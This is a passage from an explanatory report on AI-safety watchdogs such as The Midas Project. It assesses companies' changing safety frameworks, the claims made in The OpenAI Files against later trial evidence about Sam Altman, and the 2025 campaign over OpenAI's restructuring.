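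An entry about Google is weaker, but it shows why asking for comment is useful. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", so The Midas Project asked whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

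She may well be right, in which case Google's first answer was misleading. But if Google did carry out the further evaluations, it did what the quoted sentence requires. That sentence commits Google to evaluating the model, but not to publishing the results before release. Without the second question, the entry might have accused Google of skipping the tests altogether.

Journalists use the same method, sometimes with more effect because they have more readers. In April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (another name for a system card), in apparent violation of its promises. A spokesperson had told the magazine on 2 April that the card was forthcoming, but it had not appeared a week later. That July, Fortune (2025) covered xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report.

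### Vague promises and quiet edits

The xAI entry worked because the promise contained a number, which most promises do not. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they scored companies on their White House commitments, one of which was to "empower" trust and safety teams. They recommended that a commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. Some of the Seoul frameworks leave companies even more room. Meta promised security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", and Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. A company can hardly break a promise like that. Vague wording can also lead a watchdog to see a breach where a fair reader would see only a disagreement. When The Midas Project accused OpenAI of departing from its framework in early 2026, OpenAI replied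 that the wording was ambiguous.

A watchdog can reasonably mark companies down for vagueness itself, as the Seoul Tracker did. It can also print a promise's exact wording beside the accusation, so that readers can disagree with the accusation. Neither helps when the evidence is private. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, caution that a public document may not reflect what a company does internally, which could be better or worse.

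A watchdog that misses a quiet edit may accuse a company of breaking a promise it has already withdrawn, or may mistake a weakened promise for the original. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Most of the changes were trivial, such as corrected spelling, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed its framework from models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available to only those that exceed them, without changing the document's version number or date.

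Even when companies announce a new version, they often leave out much of what has changed. Zhu traced individual commitments through eight revisions that companies had explained to some extent, and counted 392 substantive changes. Readers could not have identified 64% of these changes from the companies' explanations. For about half of those, the company mentioned the general subject but not what it had changed. For the rest, which made up 30% of all the changes, it mentioned nothing relevant.

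Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. A later version refers only to acceleration "from historical rates", though the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Without the number, outsiders will find it much harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The 2025 version of its framework lets the company decide on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's list of twelve changes doesn't include this one.

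Across a slightly larger set of twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies were less likely to clearly identify a weakening than a strengthening, but that gap almost disappears if mentioning the general subject counts as identifying the change. Zhu does not infer an intention to hide anything, since the people who write summaries of the changes may simply be keen on what they have added. The exact percentages need some caution because the study relied on Claude models for much of the classification, no second person checked it independently, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied.

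Still, the results are a good argument for keeping a log like Watchtower. Zhu describes it as the closest existing effort, but notes that it doesn't measure how common unannounced changes are or test its own reliability. The best remedy would be for the companies to show their edits themselves. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of the seven revisions of its policy, but not for the largest, in February 2026, when it dropped the commitment to pause.

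### Who gets checked

A group that compares companies with their own promises will find the most to criticise in the companies that promise the most. Anthropic had the industry's most detailed policy, so it had the most to retract. A company that has promised nothing cannot appear in a log of broken promises, however careless it is. If companies conclude that detailed commitments mainly give critics material, they will write vaguer ones.

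The Midas Project has partly avoided this. The Seoul Tracker gave its worst grade to companies that had published nothing, and the Cognition campaign targeted a company for the same reason. Gallagher also describes Anthropic's case as the most important, not the worst. But her article covers four companies, all American, while four of the six signatories with no framework are based in France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The choice of targets is understandable, because pressure from American employees and customers has less effect in those countries, but the number of entries against a company does not measure how unsafe it is.

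A watchdog's choice of targets also raises questions about who runs and funds it. In June 2024 a reader complained that The Midas Project's website did not name its team or supporters, and said that, for all anyone could tell, the group could be a competitor of the company it was attacking. Johnston answered that The Midas Project was a nonprofit that would have to file public returns, and that its contributors needed some privacy because the work could make powerful enemies. A year later, OpenAI's lawyers asked the company's critics much the same question about who was behind them.

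### Do adversarial campaigns backfire?

The risk that Johnston had admitted to donors, of turning AI companies' staff against safety concerns, is serious because employees are the people a campaign most needs and is most likely to offend. Many of the safeguards that outsiders want depend on staff who argue for them in internal meetings, and those staff lose influence if their colleagues associate safety with hostile press coverage. A company that expects every document to end up in a log may also publish less. The reader who thought AI companies feared losing employees therefore concluded that campaigners should address the staff but not pick on individuals.

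Defenders of outside criticism can reply that private persuasion has its own poor record. Staff who cared about safety worked at all four of the companies that, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, weakened their promises to pause. Outside criticism may help such staff by making it harder for managers to overrule them. It need not be hostile to them, since an entry about a missing report concerns a decision by the company and can support a case that some employees were already making.

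There is little direct evidence for either view. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Johnston told Fortune (2026) that such agreement between bitter rivals was striking. After two years of campaigning, senior people in the industry could evidently still take a public position on safety, and a watchdog could still praise them for it. But the signatories were executives and leading researchers, who can speak freely, so their signatures are not evidence of how ordinary staff regard The Midas Project. A survey of employees before and after a campaign would be better evidence.

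Successful campaigns can also do harm by holding back useful technologies. Johnston believes protest movements did this when they went much too far against nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He thinks AI is different because it is uniquely dangerous. But he was a board member of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, and someone less worried about AI would weigh the risk differently. So far the worry is mostly theoretical, since Cognition only published rules for its customers and xAI only deleted the number it had failed to meet.

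## The OpenAI Files and how their claims have held up

In June 2025 The Midas Project, which had previously checked many companies on one kind of promise, joined the Tech Oversight Project in publishing The OpenAI Files. The dossier covered investors' returns, safety testing and the honesty of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Many of its accusations came from press reports and former insiders. Within a year Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had gone to trial, where several of those insiders testified under oath and Altman had to answer questions about his investments. Readers can now check some of the dossier's claims against much better evidence than existed when it was published.

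### What the dossier contains

*The OpenAI Files* (2025) is an interactive website of more than 50 pages and 10,000 words. Johnston had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent a month turning it into a report, according to Field's Verge article, *The 'OpenAI Files' will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works*. The Tech Oversight Project counted more than 200 sources. The sources include corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters, former employees' accounts and many news stories.

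The site has four main parts, which cover the restructuring (then still only a plan), Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest on the board. It also has a page of quotations from insiders and a "Vision for Change", with proposals on governance, leadership and sharing the benefits of AI. The two groups wanted OpenAI to keep its limits on investors' profits, put its mission first and accept stronger oversight. They also wanted a new investigation of Altman, according to the journalist Filonov, whose summary, *The OpenAI Files*, takes its name from the site.

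The groups said that no competitor of OpenAI had funded or helped with the work. This can be accurate without mentioning Tallinn's earlier grant to The Midas Project, because he invests in Anthropic but is not himself a competitor.

OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune, so its side of each dispute has to come from its earlier statements or from what Altman later said in court.

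### What a compilation adds

Little in the dossier was new. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) pointed out that news outlets had already reported much of it. But those stories had appeared over several years, and few people had read them all. The dossier's home page puts OpenAI's 2019 statement that it was committed to its mission "legally and personally" beside its December 2024 plan for a company that would balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Someone who read those announcements five years apart could easily have missed the change. The timing was also useful, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware were still deciding whether to allow the restructuring.

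A collection can also show a pattern. One executive who feels misled may have misunderstood, but that is less likely when several people independently make the same complaint. Some of these complaints were not independent, so two hundred sources can rest on far fewer witnesses. For example, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, got much of the evidence he gave the board in 2023 from Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer.

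Many of those witnesses had also fallen out with Altman or gone to work for his rivals. Dario Amodei left to run Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", joined him there. Murati and Sutskever each founded an AI company. The site quotes both as doubting that Altman should lead the way to AGI. It dates the quotations 15 May 2025, when The Atlantic published them in an article by Karen Hao. The article was describing what the two had told colleagues in 2023, so a hurried reader could mistake the quotations for public statements.

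Nobody had cross-examined these people, and the two groups had chosen which of their remarks to include. The OpenAI Files also covers only one company, so it gives no basis for comparing OpenAI with others. AINews remarked that such internal criticism had not emerged as clearly from Google DeepMind or Anthropic, but nobody had spent a year compiling it for those two companies.

The Files are better read as a case against OpenAI than as an archive, and some of their charges are much stronger than others. Johnston told The Verge that they were an "archival project" and that readers should draw their own conclusions. But the home page calls the restructuring "the final unmasking" of OpenAI, and Haworth said in the press release that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members" and "engaged in self-dealing".

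### The profit cap

The claim about investors' profits is the strongest in the dossier. The groups wrote that OpenAI planned to remove its cap on returns because investors insisted, although the cap existed to send the proceeds of AGI to humanity. Most of this was in OpenAI's own announcements. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures*, the groups also criticised an earlier change that had attracted less attention. By 2023 OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year, and The Economist reported that the increases would start in 2025. At that rate, the original cap of 100 times an investment doubles in about four years and reaches 1,000 times in under thirteen.

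OpenAI did not deny that it would remove the profit cap. Altman said in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did with many strong competitors. Since the restructuring, OpenAI has described the Foundation's stake as conventional equity, with all stockholders sharing proportionally in any increase in value. OpenAI was also under pressure from investors to remove the caps. Fortune (2026) reported that money OpenAI raised in 2024 would have become debt unless the company restructured and removed them.

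It is harder to say whether the public lost by the change. The Foundation received 26% of the company, a stake worth about $220 billion at the March 2026 valuation if later share sales have not diluted it. Under the old arrangement, it was entitled to everything above the caps on investors' returns, but investors could take their returns first. The Foundation is therefore probably better off with shares if OpenAI does fairly well, but much worse off if AGI brings in the enormous profits the caps were designed for.

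The Midas Project argued that the nonprofit was already entitled to the vast majority of OpenAI's future cash flows. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, called one estimate of the loss, which assumed a company worth $30.9 trillion, "deeply silly". But he agreed that most of the money OpenAI might make would come in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion. Johnston had said at the launch that the restructuring might deprive everyone of "a slice of the future", but the size of the loss depends on a forecast that nobody can yet check.

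### Altman's outside investments

In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. The two groups accused him of playing down his financial interest, because much of his fortune, then an estimated $1.6 billion, was in companies that did business with OpenAI or might do so. They had no full list of his holdings, so they put together a portfolio from public reports and presented it as their best guess.

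On 12 May 2026 Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, with the value of each holding at the end of 2025. The table compares that list, as given in Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), with the six companies Field mentioned as examples from the Files.

| Company in the Files | Business | Altman's stake on the court's list |
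|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Fusion power | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Payments software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million |
| Reddit | Online discussion | Sold by the end of 2025 |
| Rewind AI | Searchable records of a user's activity | Not listed |
| Rain AI | AI chips | Not listed |

Four of the six guesses were right. The other two are not clearly wrong, because the groups had also counted possible acquisitions and other links short of a completed deal. The three largest stakes total about $2.6 billion, roughly two thirds of Forbes's $4 billion estimate of Altman's wealth. Altman still had no direct equity in OpenAI, so what he told the Senate was literally true, but the groups were right that he had a great deal of money in its business partners.

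Owning those shares gave Altman a conflict of interest. Haworth's charge of self-dealing is more serious, because it means that Altman used his position at OpenAI for his own benefit. The evidence on Helion comes closest to supporting that charge. Altman first invested in Helion in 2015, and it still has no revenue. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with the company and vouched for the deal. When the two companies signed an agreement on future energy supplies in 2024, he said, he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign, but he had already recommended the deal by then. If the board knew about his stake, it could have taken that into account when weighing his recommendation. Outsiders don't know what he had disclosed, so they cannot tell whether the recusal was enough.

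A later proposal looks worse. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by the House Oversight Committee (2026), Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times the previous one. His own stake would have been worth about $11 billion on paper at that valuation. Some employees reportedly stayed out of an online channel about the investment because they feared their comments might end up in court.

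The evidence on other companies is weaker. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" when he led negotiations for a content deal with Reddit in May 2024. Altman replied that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms, which he called a standard recusal. Molo also raised a $10 billion computing contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman had a stake worth only $3.2 million, a tiny part of his fortune.

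The groups made a similar complaint about other directors. OpenAI treated directors as independent if they held no OpenAI equity, even if they had money in companies that stood to gain from its business. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the Files with documenting potential conflicts for directors Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo. Later evidence supports at least part of this. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), from a coalition of nonprofits called EyesOnOpenAI, notes that Taylor's company Sierra is an official OpenAI partner. It adds that D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, like Altman, held shares in Cerebras, and puts the Cerebras contract at $20 billion.

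The two groups also complained that OpenAI had announced no recusals from the restructuring decision. The recusals Altman described in court concerned deals with particular companies, so his testimony does not settle that complaint.

### What Altman told his colleagues

The most personal accusation in the Files is that Altman repeatedly lied to board members. As examples, the groups said he had falsely claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had approved an exception to a safety procedure and that one director wanted another removed. Journalists had reported such stories after the board dismissed him in November 2023. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, had also accused him publicly. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) covers an interview in which she said the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter.

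OpenAI could cite a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found in March 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The company described the dismissal as the result of a breakdown in trust. But it published only a summary of the review, and the lack of a full report has drawn complaints ever since. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a 2026 New Yorker investigation in which many current and former employees said the lack of disclosure had shocked them. Some directors told the magazine that continuing doubts about the review might require another, which the two groups had requested.

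Murati has now told the story about the lawyers under oath. In a video deposition, reported by Peters in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department saw no need for a new model to go through the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release. She said this was false. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* adds that the model, according to The New Yorker, was GPT-4 Turbo, and that Jason Kwon, the executive who later defended the subpoenas, led the legal department at the time. The testimony closely matches the Files, but the groups should not have used this as an example of lying to the board, because Murati was an executive and not a director.

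Other witnesses supported the broader accusation. Sutskever, a former director, said he spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that former directors Toner and Tasha McCauley also questioned his candour. Altman answered that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person". He said there had been misunderstandings and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

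This sworn testimony is better evidence than an unsworn magazine quotation, because lying under oath is a crime and OpenAI's lawyers could question the witnesses. But it comes largely from the people whose complaints the Files had collected. Sutskever had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since 2023, though within days of the dismissal he had changed sides and called for Altman's return. He also had a strong reason not to damage OpenAI. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that he is one of its largest known individual shareholders. The jury did not have to decide whom to believe, because it found that Musk had sued too late. It seems clear that several senior colleagues sincerely thought Altman had deceived them, but whether he meant to is still in dispute.

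The Files' claims about Altman's earlier career are less well supported. The groups claimed that senior employees had tried to remove him at all three major companies he had run. A Wall Street Journal report supports this for Loopt, his first startup, where it said senior employees had twice asked the board to dismiss him. At Y Combinator, which invests in startups, press accounts said that co-founder Paul Graham had pushed him out, which does not support the claim about senior employees. Graham denied in 2024 that Y Combinator had fired Altman, saying it had asked him to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI. The New Yorker repeated the accusations about both companies in 2026, but partly from unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman's Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*. Musk's lawyers also used older criticism of Altman's career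 in cross-examination, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported, but this does not corroborate it.

### Exit agreements and safety tests

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose all their vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned), which was likely worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it dropped the terms.

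The two groups did not believe that Altman had been unaware, because he had signed corporate documents that gave OpenAI the power to take the equity back. His signature shows that he had the chance to know about the clause, but not that he had read or remembered it, since chief executives sign many documents that their lawyers give them. The agreements themselves are undisputed and are good evidence for the groups' wider charge of secrecy. That charge has persisted. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and pressed him about safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

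The groups also wrote that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet product deadlines. The Washington Post and the Financial Times had both reported this, citing people familiar with the testing. OpenAI replied at the time that it had not cut corners and had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

The trial produced little evidence that would settle this. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes evidence about the deployment of GPT-4 in India, one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman. Microsoft had begun that test without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. This was a failure of oversight, but it happened well before the tests the newspapers described.

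OpenAI's lawyers also got Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had criticised the company's approach to safety, to concede that in her "speculative opinion" it was better than the approach at Musk's xAI. OpenAI may still have broken its own promises, but the Files lack this comparison, and someone who read only them might have concluded that the company was unusually careless for its industry.

### The official inquiries and who gets the credit

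By the time Altman testified, his investments had become a political issue. On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked OpenAI for a briefing and for all its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. He also asked for records of the audit committee that the board had set up after Altman's return to review such conflicts. The House committee was investigating whether executives could use charitable money to raise the value of companies in which they held shares.

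Four days later, ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal stock market regulator, to examine OpenAI's filings with particular care. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. One of their concerns was that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI once its shares entered pooled investment funds, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). The commission declined to comment.

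EyesOnOpenAI then asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). Several states also sent OpenAI a subpoena in June about the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to AP's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, but it does not bear on Altman's investments.

These inquiries show that officials took the issue seriously, not that Altman did anything wrong. When EyesOnOpenAI published its report card a year after the restructuring, it could cite the opening of the House investigation and the letter to the regulator, but no finding from either.

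There is also little sign that the Files prompted the inquiries. The House committee's footnotes cite Reuters, Forbes and The Wall Street Journal. In *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*, the Journal connected the inquiries with its own April 2026 article on Altman's efforts to have OpenAI back companies in which he had invested. The newspaper had written about his investments in June 2024, a year before the Files appeared, so it did not need the two groups to point them out. EyesOnOpenAI relied on evidence from the Musk trial, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project. Reporters or officials may have used the Files as a guide to the older material without mentioning them, but the Files have been clearly credited only for their research on directors' conflicts.

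The next substantial evidence will probably come from the prospectus for OpenAI's share sale. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI filed it confidentially in June 2026. The public version must describe any transaction above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, so it should give a fuller account of the deals with Helion and Cerebras. The listing has been postponed until 2027, so OpenAI has no immediate need to publish the prospectus.

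## The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

When The OpenAI Files appeared in June 2025, other critics had already spent almost five months trying to stop or change the restructuring. They wrote mainly to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. By October OpenAI had accepted part of what the critics wanted, though it is hard to tell how much they influenced that decision.

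### Why the critics wrote to two officials

Outsiders usually lack standing to sue over a charity's assets. Musk asked the office of California Attorney General Bonta to join his lawsuit, and he applied to become a relator, a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue on the state's behalf. The office refused in April 2025 because it did not see how his action served the public interest, according to Tong in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

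The attorneys general, by contrast, could block the restructuring. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) explains that Bonta can make people connected with a charity testify under oath and hand over its papers, and can ask a court to halt a transaction. The petitioners accepted that Delaware law governs the nonprofit's internal affairs, such as its bylaws and meetings, but argued that California had the stronger claim over its assets because the nonprofit had built them up there. The two offices worked together, so nobody had to settle which state's claim was stronger.

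Bonta and Jennings also had leverage without suing. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had stayed away because of the company's existing structure, and that the money OpenAI did raise was conditional on changing that structure soon. OpenAI could therefore have lost its funding because of a long court case, even if it won.

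### Two campaigns with different aims

The San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, a California nonprofit, led the first request to Bonta on 29 January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced its plan. Their coalition followed it with a 29-page petition on 9 April. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described the petition as a formal step that would require Bonta to respond. More than fifty organisations signed, including the James Irvine Foundation, the California Teamsters and the racial-justice group Color of Change. Most of them worked on issues such as housing, labour or civil rights, and became involved with OpenAI through charity law.

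The petitioners argued that OpenAI's 2019 transfer of staff and technology to a for-profit company was acceptable only because the nonprofit's board kept control. When the board tried to use that control in November 2023 by dismissing Altman, people with a financial interest in OpenAI got the decision reversed. The petitioners believed the nonprofit could no longer protect its assets and that the new plan would remove its remaining control. They wanted Bonta to investigate with forensic accountants, then sue to make OpenAI transfer the full value of its charitable assets to nonprofits entirely independent of it. They said the valuation should include the worth of the nonprofit's control and come to at least $97.4 billion, the amount Musk and other investors had offered for the assets in February.

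Their model was a series of 1990s deals in which California let nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies only if the value of their charitable assets stayed with the public. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains that this money created independent foundations such as the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation. Both signed the petition.

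The coalition's public statements sometimes exaggerated what was at stake. The San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025) put the nonprofit's assets at up to $157 billion. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, Fred Blackwell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief executive, spoke of more than $300 billion. Both figures were valuations of the whole company, in which investors also had large interests. The petition's minimum was less than a third of Blackwell's figure.

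A second group wrote to both attorneys general on 17 April and published its letter, *Not For Private Gain*, six days later. Its lead authors were Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and staff from Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* reported that the letter was 25 pages long and had more than 30 signatories. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, all Nobel laureates. Nine signatories were former OpenAI employees, according to Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (2025).

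These signatories argued that no sum could buy back the influence over AGI that the nonprofit already had, so they were not seeking a higher price. They compared the restructuring to a charity devoted to the safe use of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

OpenAI had said that it needed a more conventional structure to compete for investors and staff. Not For Private Gain replied that the existing structure was supposed to have competitive disadvantages, and that nonprofit control was the main thing that made OpenAI preferable to its rivals. It also argued that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission, so the board would need the change only if it wanted to put those interests ahead of the mission.

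The signatories asked the attorneys general to put 13 questions to OpenAI, stop the restructuring and preserve several safeguards, including the profit caps, the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI, and a legally enforceable duty to put the mission first. Another safeguard was the "stop-and-assist" commitment in OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles. OpenAI had promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The signatories also wanted the board to have its own staff and budget, and a majority of directors with no financial interest in the business.

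The two campaigns' goals were difficult to reconcile. The coalition wanted the charity's wealth separated from OpenAI, whereas Not For Private Gain wanted the charity to stay in charge of OpenAI.

### The May reversal and the open letter

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Ten days later its lawyers answered the coalition's petition, mostly by arguing that the coalition was attacking a plan nobody was considering. They wrote that there would be no "conversion" and no change of control, so there was nothing for Bonta to stop or value. They also argued that the health-care precedents had relied on a statute about health facilities, and that it was not unusual for a nonprofit to control a business, since the Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser.

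OpenAI's reply described the new plan fairly but was hard on the petitioners. When they filed, OpenAI's published plan was still for the for-profit company to "run and control" the business, and OpenAI changed it only four weeks later. OpenAI also wrote that the petitioners' legal positions echoed those of competitors who stood to gain from its downfall, and it returned to this suspicion in its subpoenas.

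The new plan satisfied neither campaign. In the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, Blackwell called for OpenAI to move its charitable assets to an independent public trust, completely separate from for-profit interests. Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May. Both campaigns then joined The Midas Project in an open letter to OpenAI, published on 4 August. OpenAI later asked about this letter in its subpoenas.

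The letter had seven questions. Encode (2025) summarised their subjects as follows:

- whether OpenAI still had a legal duty to put its charitable mission first
- whether the nonprofit would lose power
- what financial conflicts its directors had
- what would happen to the caps on investors' profits
- whether OpenAI would commercialise AGI
- whether it would keep to its charter
- what the nonprofit's operating agreement with its for-profit subsidiary contained

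More than 100 people and groups signed at first, including Hinton, the actor Stephen Fry, the Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin and the former OpenAI director Helen Toner. The Midas Project later counted more than 10,000 signatures. This was a much smaller demand than the earlier ones, since OpenAI could answer every question and still go ahead with the restructuring. Johnston said the organisers were trying to take OpenAI's leaders "at their word" about benefiting humanity and now wanted to see evidence.

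OpenAI answered several of the questions in its final documents in October. The company adopted the charter, dropped the profit caps and gave the nonprofit no special right to govern AGI. OpenAI disclosed much less about directors' conflicts of interest and the contracts between the nonprofit and the company.

### Three versions of the plan

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the final structure with the original proposal. OpenAI's reply to the petition describes the version between those two.

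| | December 2024 | May 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | Its own board; the nonprofit is only a shareholder | The nonprofit, which alone appoints directors and can remove them at any time | The nonprofit, which alone appoints directors; other shareholders can also remove some |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | "Significant", with no figure | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years |
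| Profit cap | Not mentioned | Removed | Removed |
| Safety oversight | No role for the nonprofit | General promises, but no specific power for the nonprofit | A nonprofit committee can halt releases; on safety, directors may consider only the mission |

The October version is weaker than the May one in one respect. OpenAI's lawyers had mentioned only the nonprofit's power to remove directors, but the company's final certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove them by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could use this power against a director they thought too devoted to the mission, but the nonprofit would choose the replacement.

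### What the memorandum requires

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed their agreement on 27 October 2025, and Jennings published largely similar conditions the next day. The strictest terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) concern safety. When the company's directors decide a safety or security matter, they may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, then Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings.

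Other conditions are meant to keep officials and the public informed. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to change who controls the company, change the company's mission or give up its own right to appoint directors. Bonta can hire experts to study such a proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

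Some of these terms are weaker than they look. The right to notice does not give Bonta a veto, although he kept his general powers and could still sue. The nonprofit has control only while it holds special Class N shares, which its board may give up. The company's own board decides whether a relationship compromises a director's independence. The memorandum sets no penalties, and a dispute would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the agreement was full of loopholes.

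### How far outside pressure explains the changes

The May decision to keep nonprofit control has the best-documented link to outside pressure, at least from officials. The Delaware Department of Justice said the decision came "after engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the board decided after talking to both offices and to civic leaders. Not For Private Gain had asked for nonprofit control 18 days before the announcement.

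But Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, before any of these letters, so she had noticed the problem without them. The coalition believed its January request had helped prompt Bonta's investigation, but that is its own account. OpenAI also had another motive. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that it was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. Not For Private Gain's statement mentions this possibility. The letters probably strengthened the officials' position by showing that eminent lawyers and economists would support them, but no public document shows that the letters changed anyone's mind.

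The coalition had pressed hardest on money, and the nonprofit's eventual stake of $130 billion was well above the $97.4 billion minimum in the coalition's petition. Part of the increase since January came from OpenAI's rising valuation, which would have made a stake of 9–19% worth $45 billion to $95 billion by October. The rest came from the nonprofit's larger share. The coalition, Jennings or Musk's bid could have raised the figure. Jennings had hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, and one of her stated aims was fair financial treatment for the nonprofit. Musk's bid had set a public floor, even though OpenAI called it a sham. The coalition did not get its main demand, since the shares stayed with OpenAI's own nonprofit.

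The critics failed to save the profit cap, which Not For Private Gain had asked to keep and investors had wanted removed. OpenAI gave the nonprofit a right to extra shares if the company grows very fast, but did not disclose how many. Not For Private Gain warned that this condition could make the nonprofit favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

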